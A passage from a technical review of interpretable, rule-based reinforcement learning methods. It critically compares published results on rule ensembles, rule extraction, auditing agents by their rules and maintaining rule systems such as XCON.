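Porta and Celaya start with short partial rules, most of which pair one sensor reading with one motor command, and lengthen them only where predictions fail. After a move, the learner compares its prediction with the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation. If the difference exceeds the average error, it picks two rules that applied to the move, preferring those whose predictions came closest, and combines their readings and commands into a longer rule. When the rule set is full, the learner removes rules whose predictions are nearly the same as those of the rules they came from.

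The learner values an action by the prediction of a single rule, the one with the smallest estimated error. A new rule could look perfect after one lucky prediction, so the estimate is a mixture:

estimated error = c × (the rule's own error) + (1 − c) × (average error of all predictions)

The confidence c starts at 0 and rises towards 0.99 as the agent uses the rule.

The first test was a simulated walk through a landscape to a place with food. The agent had ten detectors. Five were useful, such as those for a rock and a boat, and five were not, such as the one for a bird overhead. The shortest route took three moves. Porta and Celaya limited the agent to 200 rules, although there were 9,216 combinations of situation and action. On average over ten runs, the agent came close to the shortest route after about 40 trials. XCS, also limited to 200 rules, needed about four times as many trials.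 Porta and Celaya attribute most of the difference to their assumption that only a few sensors matter at any moment. XCS does not make this assumption, which was true of this task.

Moving targets can make a readable rule set misleading, as two rules from the trained agent show. One rule is to go west if the rock is in sight, and the other adds the condition that water is nearby. Water is always nearby in this landscape, so the rules are equivalent. But the first had a value of 74.70 with an error of 15.02, and the second a value of 79.73 with an error of 2.19. The agent had updated the first rule 250 times, often with poor early targets, and the second only 27 times, all of them later. The second rule therefore looked far more accurate, and the agent relied on it. Someone reading the two rules would reasonably conclude that water matters. Porta and Celaya expect the learner to delete the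 redundant rule eventually.

In Porta and Celaya's second test, the task was to coordinate the legs of a simulated six-legged robot. Twelve detectors show which legs are in the air and which are further forward than a neighbour, giving 4,096 possible situations, and the robot can raise or lower its legs in 64 combinations. It loses 50 points for a fall and earns an average of 25 per step with the best gait. Q-learning with a table could eventually reach an optimal gait, but it needed about ten times as many steps as learning with partial rules. When they added six detectors that switched on at random, tabular Q-learning found no reasonable gait in 5,000 steps, while the rule learner did almost as well as before.

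They also measured how much experience the search for rules took by keeping the rules from a finished run, resetting all the values to zero and training again. Learning was then about twice as fast, so finding the rules had taken roughly as much experience as learning their values. An expert's rules would probably save less, because the reused rules came from an agent that had already solved the task. The search was still necessary, because an agent with only the initial short rules learned not to lift a leg while a neighbouring leg was in the air but never learned to walk.

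Combining hand-written and learned rules also worked. In a harder version, where the robot had to change direction every ten steps, Porta and Celaya wrote the rules against falling and left the rest to the learner. The resulting gait performed about as well as their best hand-programmed one. But the learner could keep up to 10,000 rules in the walking tests, far too many for a person to check.

### Counting true clauses

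The Tsetlin machine finds rules by changing which features each rule includes, rather than by breeding or joining rules. It has a fixed number of clauses, each of which combines some true-or-false features, or their negations, with "and". Each clause has a small counter, called a Tsetlin automaton, for every feature and every negation. Feedback moves the counter up or down, and the feature or negation enters or leaves the clause when its counter passes the midpoint. To predict a number, the machine counts the true clauses and scales the result. Feedback makes more clauses true when the prediction is too low and fewer when it is too high.

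The machine normally learns from fixed answers, and researchers had to change it in two ways for TD targets. The usual counters have 128 positions on each side of the midpoint, so a clause takes a long time to drop a feature that it picked up from misleading early targets. This delayed learning by several orders of magnitude, so the researchers used much shorter counters. A count can also only take certain values. If neighbouring values are 0.2 apart, a correction of 0.05 has no effect. The modified machine therefore takes a full step of 0.2 with a probability of one in four, which gives the right correction on average.

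The main test was a 10 × 10 grid with internal walls, where the agent loses 1 point per move and has to find the shortest path to a goal. The Tsetlin machine agent learned with Sarsa and had 8,000 clauses. The baseline was a neural network with two hidden layers of five units each. At its highest learning rate, the network found the shortest path in fewer than 200 episodes but did not follow that path reliably afterwards. The Tsetlin machine needed about 4,000 episodes with ordinary one-step targets.

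Multi-step TD learning closed most of this gap. The target adds up the rewards of the next n moves before using an estimate for everything after them:

target = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + Q(sₙ,aₙ)

Rewards here are not discounted. The Tsetlin machine needed about 1,400 episodes with two-step targets and about 250 with five-step targets. A larger share of each five-step target consists of rewards the agent has received, and information about the goal travels five cells at a time instead of one. The network did not benefit from longer targets. These results are averages over five runs.

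The network was tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger, better-tuned one would probably do much better. The result is also less readable than it sounds, because the machine used 8,000 clauses. A plain table would need at most 400 values, since the grid has at most 100 cells and four actions.

### One rule ensemble per action

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, handle moving targets by keeping them fixed for a while. Their method, rule-based Q-learning, gives each action its own set of weighted rules, whose weights add up to the action's value. Each rule consists of threshold tests, such as "the velocity is at most 0".

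The agent stores the state, action, reward and next state of every step in a replay memory. It trains on random samples from this memory because successive steps are too similar to make good training data. It computes the usual Q-learning targets, but takes the value of the next state from a second copy of the rules, the target model. The target model stays fixed for a set number of steps, and then the agent replaces it with a copy of the current rules. Between updates, finding rules is an ordinary supervised learning problem. DQN also uses a replay memory and a target model, but with a neural network instead of rules.

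The first rules come from orthogonal gradient boosting, which adds one rule at a time and recalculates all the weights after each addition. It takes this recalculation into account when choosing a rule. Suppose the targets for buying on four evenings are 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the agent has one rule, with a weight of 2, that is true on the first two evenings. The only remaining error is on the third evening. Candidate A is true only on that evening, and candidate B is true on the first three.

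If the old weight had to stay at 2, A would be the better choice. But if the weights can change, B works equally well. It gets a weight of 1, the old rule's weight falls to 1, and the sums are again 2, 2, 1 and 0. Orthogonal gradient boosting recognises this because it scores a candidate by

|φ·g⊥| / ‖φ⊥‖

Here φ lists where the candidate is true, g lists the errors, and ⊥ means the algorithm first removes whatever the existing rules could produce with different weights. Both candidates score 1. A method that considers B can find general rules that simpler boosting would pass over.

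After this initial stage, the number of rules stays the same. At each update, the algorithm removes the rule whose weight is closest to zero, recalculates the remaining weights, adds the best new rule it finds and recalculates the weights again. It repeats these steps until the error on the sample stops falling or it reaches a limit.

A small weight doesn't always mean that a rule is unimportant. In the example, the old rule's weight halved although nothing about its two evenings had changed. The algorithm also evaluates rules on a random sample, so it could drop a rule for a rare but dangerous situation that the sample doesn't include. According to the published pseudocode, the algorithm can replace rules after every step the agent takes, so a person who inspected the rules during training could find different ones a moment later.

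### What the scores support

Yang and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Cliff Walk is the grid beside a cliff described earlier, and Taxi and Postman involve collecting and delivering people or items on a grid. They compared the method with others including a Q-table, DQN, PPO and advantage actor–critic (A2C), which learns a policy and values together. The rule-based agent had ten rules per action, and the scores are averages over ten runs.

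| Task | Rules | Q-table | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −147.65 | −148.99 | −147.51 | −157.24 | −150.4 |
| Cliff Walk | −13.00 | −13.00 | −13.00 | −14.62 | −101.31 |
| Taxi | −21.49 | 10.60 | 3.27 | not given | −64.14 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Postman, 4 × 4 | 34.25 | 34.83 | 22.95 | −90.28 | 24.52 |
| Postman, 5 × 5 | 32.51 | 35.75 | 33.84 | 15.79 | −58.11 |
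| Postman, 7 × 7 | 28.60 | 28.23 | 27.26 | 2.87 | −91.58 |

Higher scores are better. The Blackjack figures are presumably the share of hands won, since a player cannot earn an average reward that high.

Yang and colleagues claim that their rules "match or exceed" the performance of representative methods. This is false for Taxi, where the rules scored 32 points lower than the Q-table and 25 lower than DQN. They also scored lower than both on the 5 × 5 Postman grid. They trailed the Q-table by only 3.24 points there, but the standard deviations are 0.54 and 0.11, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

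The Q-table did at least as well as the rules on five of the seven tasks. The rules scored higher only in Mountain Car, by 1.34 points with standard deviations of about 9, and on the largest Postman grid, by 0.37 points with a standard deviation of 4.89 for the table. These leads are too small relative to the standard deviations to be meaningful, so no task in the study gives good evidence that rules improve the score of an agent that could have used a table. The better argument for the rules is that they came close to the table on six tasks with only ten rules per action.

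The comparison with PPO makes the method look stronger than it is. PPO scored −101.31 on Cliff Walk, where the best path scores −13, and −91.58 on a Postman grid where a simple table scored 28.23. These scores suggest unsuitable settings or too little training. Yang and colleagues took the algorithms from a standard library but do not report the settings or the length of training. They also give no learning curves for the seven tasks, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether the rules speed up learning.

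They blame the poor Taxi result on the fixed number of rules, which they consider too small for such a complex task. That is plausible, but they did not test it by running Taxi with more rules. The rules' use of threshold tests may also have contributed. A taxi's destination is one of several named places with no natural order. If the places are numbered 1 to 4, a single rule made of thresholds can't include places 1 and 3 without also including place 2.

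Yang and colleagues tested the number of rules only on Mountain Car, using between 5 and 50 rules per action. Ten rules gave the highest reward, and 50 gave the highest success rate. The agent loses 1 point per step, so with 50 rules it probably reached the flag more often but took longer routes. They attribute the lower reward with many rules to overfitting, meaning the extra rules fit chance patterns in the sample. The best number therefore depends on whether the designer cares more about speed or reliability, and this one task gives little guidance for others. They also say they will test how often to update the rules, but report no results.

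### What the theorems cover

Yang and colleagues support the method with three theorems. The second comes from earlier work on fitting models with few terms. It compares an ensemble of k rules with a reference ensemble of k₀ rules and guarantees that, after enough replacements, the squared error is at most ε higher than the reference's. The condition is

k + 1 ≥ k₀(1 + 16/λ²)

where λ describes how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their best values. If λ is 1, the learner needs about 17 times as many rules as the reference. Ten rules would then not satisfy the condition even for a reference with a single rule, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about the agents in the experiments.

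According to the third theorem, the learned values f converge to f̂, which here stands for the correct values given the current target model. The proof assumes that a rule ensemble can reproduce these values exactly. It then uses the second theorem to show that

(f − f̂)² ≤ ε

and concludes that f − f̂ ≤ ε. The last step is wrong. Taking the square root gives |f − f̂| ≤ √ε, so if ε is 0.01, the values could be off by 0.1 instead of 0.01. The second theorem also bounds an expected error, so even the corrected limit applies to a typical error across situations and not to each one.

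A smaller ε would fix the arithmetic, but the theorem would still cover only a fixed target. It shows that the agent can fit its target values between two updates of the target model. It does not show that those values ever settle, and Q-learning with weighted sums can diverge even when the features stay the same. In rule-based Q-learning the features change too, so the experiments are the only evidence that the whole process works.

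### Searching for rule lists without values

An agent can avoid moving targets by not learning values. In Michigan classifier systems, such as XCS, single rules compete with each other, while in Pittsburgh systems whole rule sets compete. Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2023) compare the two in *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and note that Michigan systems are the usual choice in reinforcement learning. In *BASIL*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025) also have whole rule sets compete, and each set is an ordered list of rules that prescribe actions.

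BASIL starts with 200 random rule lists and lets each one control the agent for five episodes. A list's fitness is its average reward minus a penalty for every test it contains. The best lists become parents. A child takes its first few rules from one parent and the rest from another, and random changes then alter a threshold or an action, or add or remove a rule. An archive keeps the best list for each combination of length and average threshold, so short lists survive alongside longer ones. A list's average reward does not depend on any value estimates, so it varies only by chance.

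| Task | BASIL score | Rules | Tests | DQN score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500.0 | 1 | 2 | 500.0 |
| Mountain Car | −88.7 | 5 | 7 | −108.2 |
| Acrobot | −75.1 | 3 | 7 | −94.2 |

Acrobot is a two-link arm that has to swing its tip up to a given height. Each row describes one typical run, and Shahnazari and colleagues do not report the spread between runs. They chose the best of many lists by testing each on five episodes, which favours lists that happened to get easy starting positions. It is unclear whether the final scores come from new episodes.

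Even so, BASIL's Mountain Car result is far better than the −147.65 of rule-based Q-learning, and BASIL used fewer rules. Yang and colleagues show a trained agent with 18 rules and 33 tests for this task, while BASIL's has 5 and 7. DQN scored −147.51 in the study by Yang and colleagues and −108.2 in the BASIL study, so the two studies probably trained and tested their agents differently. The usual threshold for success is −110. If DQN scored lower in the first study because it had too little training, the rules of Yang and colleagues matched a weak baseline on this task as well.

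BASIL's list, as printed, amounts to "push in the direction the car is already moving". The first rule is to push right if the car is moving right. The second and third rules apply only on the right-hand slope, beyond position 0.30, and the second pushes the car left at practically any speed it can have there. The fourth rule is to push left if the position is below 0.60, which is always true by then, so the agent never reaches the fifth rule or the default. The penalty on tests did not remove the superfluous rules in the seven generations before the search ended.

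This also helps explain why so few rules were enough. A good policy for Mountain Car fits in one sentence, but the value of each action changes with every position and speed. An agent that learns values needs rules for those differences even when they don't affect its choice. BASIL doesn't learn these values, so a reader can't inspect them. It also wasn't tested on a task like Taxi, where a good policy may need many more rules. Shahnazari and colleagues announce a systematic study of how the score depends on the number of rules, and the archive would make one easy, but they publish only one rule list per task.

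They also call the method sample-efficient, but by their own figures BASIL used about 15 times as many episodes as DQN on Mountain Car. It ran seven generations of 200 lists with five episodes each, or 7,000 episodes, while DQN used 460. BASIL did need less computing time, less than 40 seconds against 184 for DQN. The extra episodes hardly matter in a fast simulator, but if each episode were a week of real trading, DQN would need almost nine years and BASIL about 135.

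## What people can learn from the rules: worked readings, audits and user studies

BASIL's rule list for Mountain Car amounts to "push in the direction the car is already moving". Anyone who knows this can predict what the agent will do but can't tell whether another policy would reach the flag sooner. People who inspect an agent may want to know which condition applied, why the agent preferred this action, what it will do in a new situation, and whether its policy is good. Rules that answer one of these questions may not help with another.

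### What a rule-based state answers

A rule-based state shows exactly which condition applied when the agent acted. If the trading agent bought on an evening when the price was low and volume was high, anyone with that day's figures can test the rules and get the same result. The agent had no other information, so nothing else about the market can have influenced its choice.

Explaining why the agent preferred to buy is harder. A table might show a value of €2 for buying and €1 for holding, and the agent takes the higher one. That explains the choice but not where the values came from. If we ignore discounting, the agent may have gained €2 every time it bought in this state. Or it may have gained €5 nine times in ten and lost €25 the tenth time, which also averages €2. Most traders would want to know which, but they can't find out from the table because the agent keeps only the estimate.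 A designer who wants readers to see the possible losses has to record them separately.

The value also depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the agent tends to sell too early, buying gets a low value even when the share was a good purchase. A reader who sees the low value next to "buy" can't tell that the mistake is in the selling.

A reader who has the rules and the values can predict what the agent will do in a new situation, provided the agent has stopped learning and exploring. This works even for a crash unlike anything in training. But if the crash produces a pattern of rules that the agent never visited, the values for that pattern are still the starting values, so the agent's choice is arbitrary even though the reader can predict it correctly.

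Only test episodes can show whether the policy is good. Because of aliasing, every row can look sensible while the agent loses money. Readers can still use the rules to find places to check for mistakes.

### Reading a Blackjack hand

Yang and colleagues published the rules that their rule-based Q-learning agent found for Blackjack. The player sees one of the dealer's cards and tries to get as close to 21 as possible without going over. On each turn, the player can "hit" (take another card) or "stick" (stop). The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. An ace counts as 11, and is called usable, if that doesn't take the hand over 21.

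Suppose the player has 20 without a usable ace and the dealer shows a 10. At least two rules for sticking are true:

| Condition | Weight for sticking |
|---|---|
| The hand is at least 20 | +0.349 |
| The hand is between 8 and 20, and the dealer's card is at least 9 | −0.538 |

Reading only the first rule would suggest that the agent favors sticking here, while reading only the second would suggest the opposite. Their weights add up to −0.189, which isn't necessarily the full value of sticking because other rules for sticking may also apply. A rule for hands of at least 17 without a usable ace adds −0.769 to the value of hitting. Sticking still has the higher value once the remaining rules are included. It is clearly the right choice, because any card but an ace would take the player over 21, so hitting loses at once 12 times in 13.

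The rule with a weight of −0.538 covers every hand from 8 to 20, and most of those are weak against a strong dealer, so its negative weight isn't advice against sticking on 20. The weight of +0.349 raises the estimate for the best hands. Neither weight is the agent's estimate for a hand of 20.

Yang and colleagues make this mistake themselves. For a hand of 20 with a usable ace, they read the same −0.538 as a sign that hitting might be better. A weight for sticking can't show that, because the agent compares the sums for both actions. They list only two rules for hitting with a usable ace, one for hands of up to 14 and one for dealer's cards of up to 3. Neither applies to a 20 against a 10, so by their list hitting has a value of exactly 0. That value comes from a gap in the rules rather than any experience of hitting, so it isn't evidence of an even chance of winning and losing.

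Readable weights make some errors easy to catch, in a way that nobody could by checking a single weight in a neural network. One blackjack rule covers hitting when the player has a usable ace and a total of at most 14, and the dealer shows 3 to 7. Its weight is 0.107 in the published figure but 1.107 in the text. No other listed rule for hitting applies to such a hand, so this weight is the whole estimated value of hitting. No hand can earn more than 1, so 0.107 is almost certainly the right number.

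Readers also need to be careful when interpreting the sign of a weight. In Mountain Car, pushing right has a weight of −28.2 whenever the car is not moving right, which Yang and colleagues describe as a strong penalty on that action. But every step gives a reward of −1, so every action has a negative value until the car reaches the flag. Part of the −28.2 may reflect how far the car still has to go. Readers would have to compare it with the weights for the other actions to see how much of it counts against pushing right.

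### Comparing agents by their rules

Someone who understands one agent may want to know whether a second one behaves the same way, for example before replacing the first. An obvious shortcut is to compare their rules. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, tested this on CartPole and Acrobot with eight neural networks per task. The networks received the raw measurements as input, so the rules describe their behavior but do not serve as their states.

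To make the descriptions comparable, Liu divided the range of each measurement into four bins and used the same bins for all eight agents. CartPole has four measurements, which give 256 combinations of bins, and Acrobot has six, which give 4,096. Each combination is a possible condition for a rule. Liu paired each condition with the action the agent took most often under it, and kept the pair as a rule if that action appeared at least eight times under the condition in the agent's training log and made up at least 70 per cent of the cases.

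Liu measured the overlap between two agents by dividing the number of rules they share by the number that at least one of them has. On CartPole, the average overlap across all 28 pairs of agents was 0.56. One pair, with an overlap of 0.58, shared 77 conditions and had the same action for each. Liu then had these two agents choose actions in 10,000 new situations, half from each agent's own play. They chose the same action in 51.4 per cent of the situations. Always guessing the more frequent action of the agent that was playing would have been right in 51.3 per cent.

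This happened because, in situations from one agent's play, that agent chose left and right about equally often, while the other chose the same action nearly every time (4,994 of 5,000 times in one case and all 5,000 in the other). The two agents evidently encounter different situations. Liu suspects that the bins also contributed, because two agents can have the same most frequent action in a bin and still disagree in many situations inside it.

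A third reason may be low coverage. In separate tests on CartPole, an agent's own rules applied to only 48 per cent of its steps on average, and matched the network's action in 89 per cent of those. Overlap also counts every rule once, however rarely it applies, while agreement depends on the situations the agents visit most. The result shows that overlap can be badly misleading, but Liu tested agreement for only one pair, so it is unclear how often this happens.

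The rules for Acrobot had much less in common:

| | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| Possible conditions | 256 | 4,096 |
| Conditions in at least one agent's rules | 193 | 608 |
| Average share of those in one agent's rules | 60% | 35% |
| Conditions in all eight agents' rules | 38 | 2 |
| Conditions with the same action in all eight | 38 | 0 |
| Average overlap between two agents | 0.56 | 0.10 |

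Liu also combined the eight sets of rules into one policy. It follows the matching rule whose action was most consistent in the logs, and uses the average of the networks when no rule matches. On CartPole, rules covered 98.3 per cent of this policy's steps, but it scored only 206 on average. Four of the eight networks scored the maximum of 500. On Acrobot, rules covered 95.7 per cent of the steps and the policy scored −443, where −500 is the worst possible score. Because the networks sometimes act at random during training, Liu rebuilt the rules from the action each network preferred in each logged situation. Coverage barely changed, at 95.4 per cent, but the score rose to −142, so policies with similarly high coverage can perform very differently.

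In another experiment on CartPole, Liu forced agents to obey their own rules during training and regularly updated the rules from the resulting log. Coverage rose from 48 to 76 per cent, but agreement between the rules and the networks fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the average score fell from 327 to 272. No agent ever dropped a rule. An auditor with only the log would have found strong support for the rules, but this evidence was misleading because, on average, 68 per cent of the observations behind the final rules came from actions that the rules themselves had forced.

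Liu protects the logs against tampering with a hash chain, in which each record contains a code computed from its own content and the previous code. When Liu changed one reward in a copy of a log, the checking program rejected the copy at the first step. Such a chain shows that nobody edited the log afterwards, but not whether the program recorded events accurately or why the agent acted as it did.

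Some of this also applies to agents with rule-based states. If two such agents use the same pattern table and prefer the same action for a given row, they prefer it in every situation that row covers. Unlike Liu's networks, they can't differ within a bin, but the drawback is aliasing, because they can't distinguish between situations in the same row. Two agents may still visit different rows, so an auditor should weight each row by how often an agent visits it and check the rows that only one agent has learned.

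### Extracting rules from a trained policy

Post-hoc extraction derives rules from a policy that already works, so the rules can be compared with that policy directly. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, extracted rules from a network that played a level of a Mario game. Because several actions are often about equally good, the researchers adapted CN2, a rule-learning algorithm from 1989, to accept every action whose probability was at least 90 per cent of the best action's in that situation. The algorithm could then pick whichever of these gave the simplest rules.

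In a small test, an agent had to reach the top right corner of a 20 × 20 grid, where going up and going right were equally good in most cells. Ordinary CN2 divided the grid into several arbitrary regions, while the adapted version needed only two rules: go right until the edge, then go up. Those rules did not account for a patch of mud in the middle that the original policy had learned to avoid.

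The same thing happened on a larger scale in Mario. The algorithm produced ten short rules, such as moving right if there is a red coin ahead and a brick in a particular place. Seven of the ten prescribe jumping. Jumping is the best action most of the time, but Mario has to move right to finish the level, and an agent that followed these rules did not score well. Coppens and colleagues then ran the network, recorded every situation in which the rules gave a different action, and used these cases to split the rules that had failed. One rule with two conditions gained a more specific version with seven conditions. The refined list scored about as well as the network over 50 episodes.

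Coppens and colleagues sensibly recommend the first list as an overview and the refinements as details. But an agent that follows only the first list, which is easy to read, plays badly, and the refinements it needs to play well make the list longer and harder to read. Someone who reads only the overview learns what the network usually does but misses the exceptions that let it finish the level.

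*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) turns a trained network into an ordered list of rules that can perform the task itself. The rules are written in Prolog, a logic programming language. Fidelity here is the share of situations in which the list gives the network's preferred action. "Coarse" rules can use fewer thresholds for each measurement than "fine" ones.

| Task | Rules | Fidelity | Return of the rules | Return of the network |
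|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, coarse | 9 | about 90% | about 210 | 489.8 |
| CartPole, fine | about 120 | above 95% | 479.6 | 489.8 |
| Acrobot, fine | about 85 | above 95% | −84.7 | −84.3 |
| LunarLander, fine | about 300 | about 78% | 155 | 221 |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 grid | 9 | 91% | 0.950 | 0.966 |

The coarse CartPole list and the DoorKey list have the same number of rules and almost the same fidelity. One loses more than half the network's return and the other loses hardly any. Garrido-Merchán gives an exact formula for the difference in return:

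J(network) − J(rules) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s)A(s), summed over the situations where they disagree

J is the average discounted return. The weight d(s) is the discounted share of time the network spends in situation s. A(s) is how much the return would rise if the agent took the network's action once in s and followed the rules from then on. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 100. If the network and the rules choose different actions 10 per cent of the time, and A(s) is 0.001 each time, the loss is 0.01. If A(s) is 0.5 each time, the loss is 5. Fidelity measures only how often the actions differ, so it is the same in both cases.

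A(s) can also be negative, which means the rules are better than the network. Garrido-Merchán stopped some networks early in their training on a small key-and-door task, extracted rules from them, and edited the rules, keeping only edits that increased the return. After at most two edits, the rules reached the highest possible return in 14 of 15 runs and came very close in the other. They outperformed the network in all 15, although their fidelity to it was only about 71 per cent.

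The DoorKey rules also worked on grids of other sizes, with returns of 0.947 on a 6 × 6 grid and 0.988 on a 16 × 16 grid. Decision trees that used absolute positions, such as "the agent is in column 5 or higher", had a return of zero on both. Trees that used positions relative to the agent did as well as the rules, so the choice of conditions mattered here rather than the choice between rules and trees. Designers of rule-based states also have to choose conditions, and they do so before training begins.

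Extraction lets an engineer train the agent with whatever method works best, get rules from systems already in use, and produce both a short overview and a detailed list from the same policy. But if the network still makes the decisions, a reader who relies on rules with 90 per cent fidelity will be wrong one time in ten and won't know when. Replacing the network with the rules, as in Garrido-Merchán's experiments, removes this problem but makes the agent's performance depend on the rules.

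With a rule-based state, by contrast, the description people read is the one the agent uses to decide, as long as the agent uses a table or a short sum. The agent also keeps values for the actions it rejected, which none of the extracted lists includes. Extraction is the natural choice for an agent that already performs well as a network. A rule-based state makes more sense when someone must be able to check the exact basis of each decision, or wants to follow the agent as it learns.

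### Catching a wrong strategy

Readable conditions are most useful when they show that an agent has learned the wrong thing. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse et al., 2024) describes a well-known case in Pong. The agents base decisions on named features of objects and the relations between them, and these features showed that one agent was relying on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of following the ball. The computer opponent's paddle tracks the ball, so an agent can score highly this way, but it plays worse once the opponent behaves differently. Because the features had names, the researchers could remove the misleading ones and train an agent that followed the ball.

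Ordinary test scores would not have revealed this, because the opponent behaved the same way in tests as in training. The readable features did not show that the strategy was bad either. A person had to notice that the opponent's paddle shouldn't matter so much, and then change the game to check.

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* turns this kind of check into a procedure called LEGIBLE. It extracts rules from a trained network and keeps those that apply at least 1 per cent of the time and, when they apply, match at least 90 per cent of the network's choices. These figures are for single rules, and the paper gives no fidelity figure for the whole policy. A person then specifies symmetries of the task. In PAC-Man, for example, a rule about going north should also hold for east, south and west when rotated. LEGIBLE makes the network follow each family of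 rotated rules and measures whether the score improves. If it does, the network had learned something in one direction but not in the others.

One rule, not to go north when there is no food in that direction and a wall is in the way, exposed a weakness. The networks had not learned this rule properly for the other directions. For some directions, they had learned only narrower versions with several irrelevant conditions, so they sometimes wasted moves by walking into walls.

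Between 5 and 16 per cent of the rule families in the eleven tasks improved the score significantly. The lower end is weak evidence, because a test with a 5 per cent threshold can flag up to one in twenty harmless families by chance. Random rules of similar length exposed far fewer weaknesses in PAC-Man but more in three of the five driving tasks, so the symmetries didn't always help.

Combining the useful families raised the average score in all eleven tasks. In the original PAC-Man level, this use of the rules raised it from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6, whereas training the network for twice as long gave 1,552.4. With a rule-based state, a designer could run the same test without extracting anything first, by comparing the learned values in rows that should be equivalent, such as "wall to the north" and "wall to the east".

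### Do people understand the rules?

Every reading so far comes from researchers, who know how the agents work. Experiments on rules outside reinforcement learning give some idea of how other people would manage. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues gave people sets of if-then rules and asked them to work out a system's answer, check a suggested answer, or judge whether a change in the input would make a suggested answer right or wrong. More complicated rules generally took people longer, and newly defined concepts caused more difficulty than repeated variables.

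The number of rules is a doubtful measure of readability. Garrido-Merchán's DoorKey list has about nine rules, but several of them use the concept "next step on a shortest path" to the goal, the key or the door, which a separate search program computes. A reader has to understand or trust that concept to follow the rules. In the smaller key-and-door task, the full program behind a list of eight rules is 133 lines long. For a rule-based state, a few extra tests on plain measurements may be easier to follow than one short condition with an unfamiliar name.

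Lage and colleagues gave people tasks close to identifying which condition applied and predicting what a system will do, but the tasks didn't involve learned values, which cause much of the difficulty in the Blackjack example. Yang and colleagues, Liu, Garrido-Merchán, and Coppens and colleagues report no experiments with readers, and Raman and colleagues only simulated a user who corrects the agent's inputs. Liu expressly does not claim that the rules are explanations people can understand, and Garrido-Merchán treats readability as a stand-in for goals such as auditing and does not measure it. None of these studies shows that people understand an agent better because its state consists of rules.

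A direct test could compare three groups of readers. Researchers would give the first group an agent trained with a pattern table, the second an agent trained with a weighted sum of the same rules, and the third a set of rules extracted from a neural network. Readers would predict actions in new situations (including some the rules don't cover), explain why the agent preferred one action to another, and look for a planted mistake, such as treating two situations as the same when a rule should distinguish them. The experiment should also record readers' confidence, because people who read a clear rule and draw the wrong conclusion may be worse off than people who know they can't read a network.

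## Writing, checking and changing the rules: evidence on upkeep

A readable rule is easy to edit. A trader can raise the threshold for "high volume" from the monthly average to one and a half times that average by changing one number. But the agent learned its values under the old definition, and someone has to decide what to do with them.

### What an edit does to the values

Adding a rule does the least harm. With three rules and three actions, the trading agent's pattern table has eight rows and 24 values. A fourth rule, such as "the whole market fell today", splits every row in two, making 48 values. The designer can copy each old value into both new rows, so the agent behaves exactly as before until it learns where the two rows differ. It is better not to copy the visit counts, because if the step size shrinks as they grow, the agent would treat each new row as thoroughly tested and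 correct it too slowly.

Deleting a rule merges rows. Suppose buying has a value of 0.8 after 90 visits to one row and −0.2 after 10 visits to the other. The average weighted by visits is

(90 × 0.8 + 10 × (−0.2)) / 100 = 0.7

The starting value of 0.7 is sensible only if the two kinds of evening keep occurring in a nine-to-one ratio. If they become equally common, the value should be 0.3. The agent will now also buy on the rare evenings when buying loses money, and nobody can recover the two old values from 0.7 without a copy of the old table.

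Moving a threshold is the easiest edit to get wrong, because the table looks the same afterwards. Suppose buying is worth 0.2 when volume is between 1 and 1.5 times its average and 1.0 when it is higher, and both cases are equally common. With the threshold at 1, the agent learns a value of 0.6 for high volume. When the trader moves the threshold to 1.5, the correct value becomes 1.0, but the table still contains 0.6. Ignoring noise, an agent with a fixed step size of 0.1 gets within 0.05 of the correct value after 20 more visits. An agent that averages all its visits, including 100 under the old definition, needs 700 more. Until the value is corrected, it also affects other rows, because the agent uses it in the target for any action that leads to the high-volume state.

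An engineer who has kept the raw observations can apply the new rule to the old evenings and retrain the agent on them. This isn't possible if the log records only which rules were true, because "volume above average" could mean 1.2 or 1.8 times the average.

In a weighted sum, a new rule can start with a weight of zero, which leaves the estimate unchanged. Deleting a rule is riskier, even if it seems redundant. With the earlier weights of 3.0 and −2.4 for two rules that are always true together, removing the second raises their contribution to the estimate from 0.6 to 3.0.

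### XCON

The best direct evidence on maintenance comes from expert systems, programs whose rules people wrote by hand and kept in use for years. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure computers, most of which were unique because customers could choose from so many components. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

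Wright (1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge changed each year. In his view, the most serious drawback to emerge after Digital began using the system in 1981 was the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid. His figure agrees with the one in the 1987 paper, but the two are not independent, because his source, Bachant, co-wrote that paper. A count of changed rules doesn't show how many hours the work took or how many changes corrected mistakes.

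The way XCON organised its knowledge may have caused some of the trouble. In *Configuration Expert Systems*, Neumann compared XCON with three other configuration systems and concluded that configuration tasks need an architecture very different from conventional rules.

XCON's rules prescribed what to do, so when the right decision changed, a person had to change a rule. An agent with a rule-based state can handle some of these changes alone by relearning its values, but it can't add a distinction its rules lack. Much of XCON's upkeep came from changes to Digital's products, and a new type of component would require new conditions in either kind of system. Learning would therefore probably save less work at a company like Digital than in a setting where the rules' conditions stay the same and only the best actions change.

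An engineer who edited XCON could test the change on old orders straight away, but after an edit to a rule-based state, the agent first has to relearn some of its values. A test before then may show the effects of outdated values more than those of the new rule.

### Corrections as exceptions

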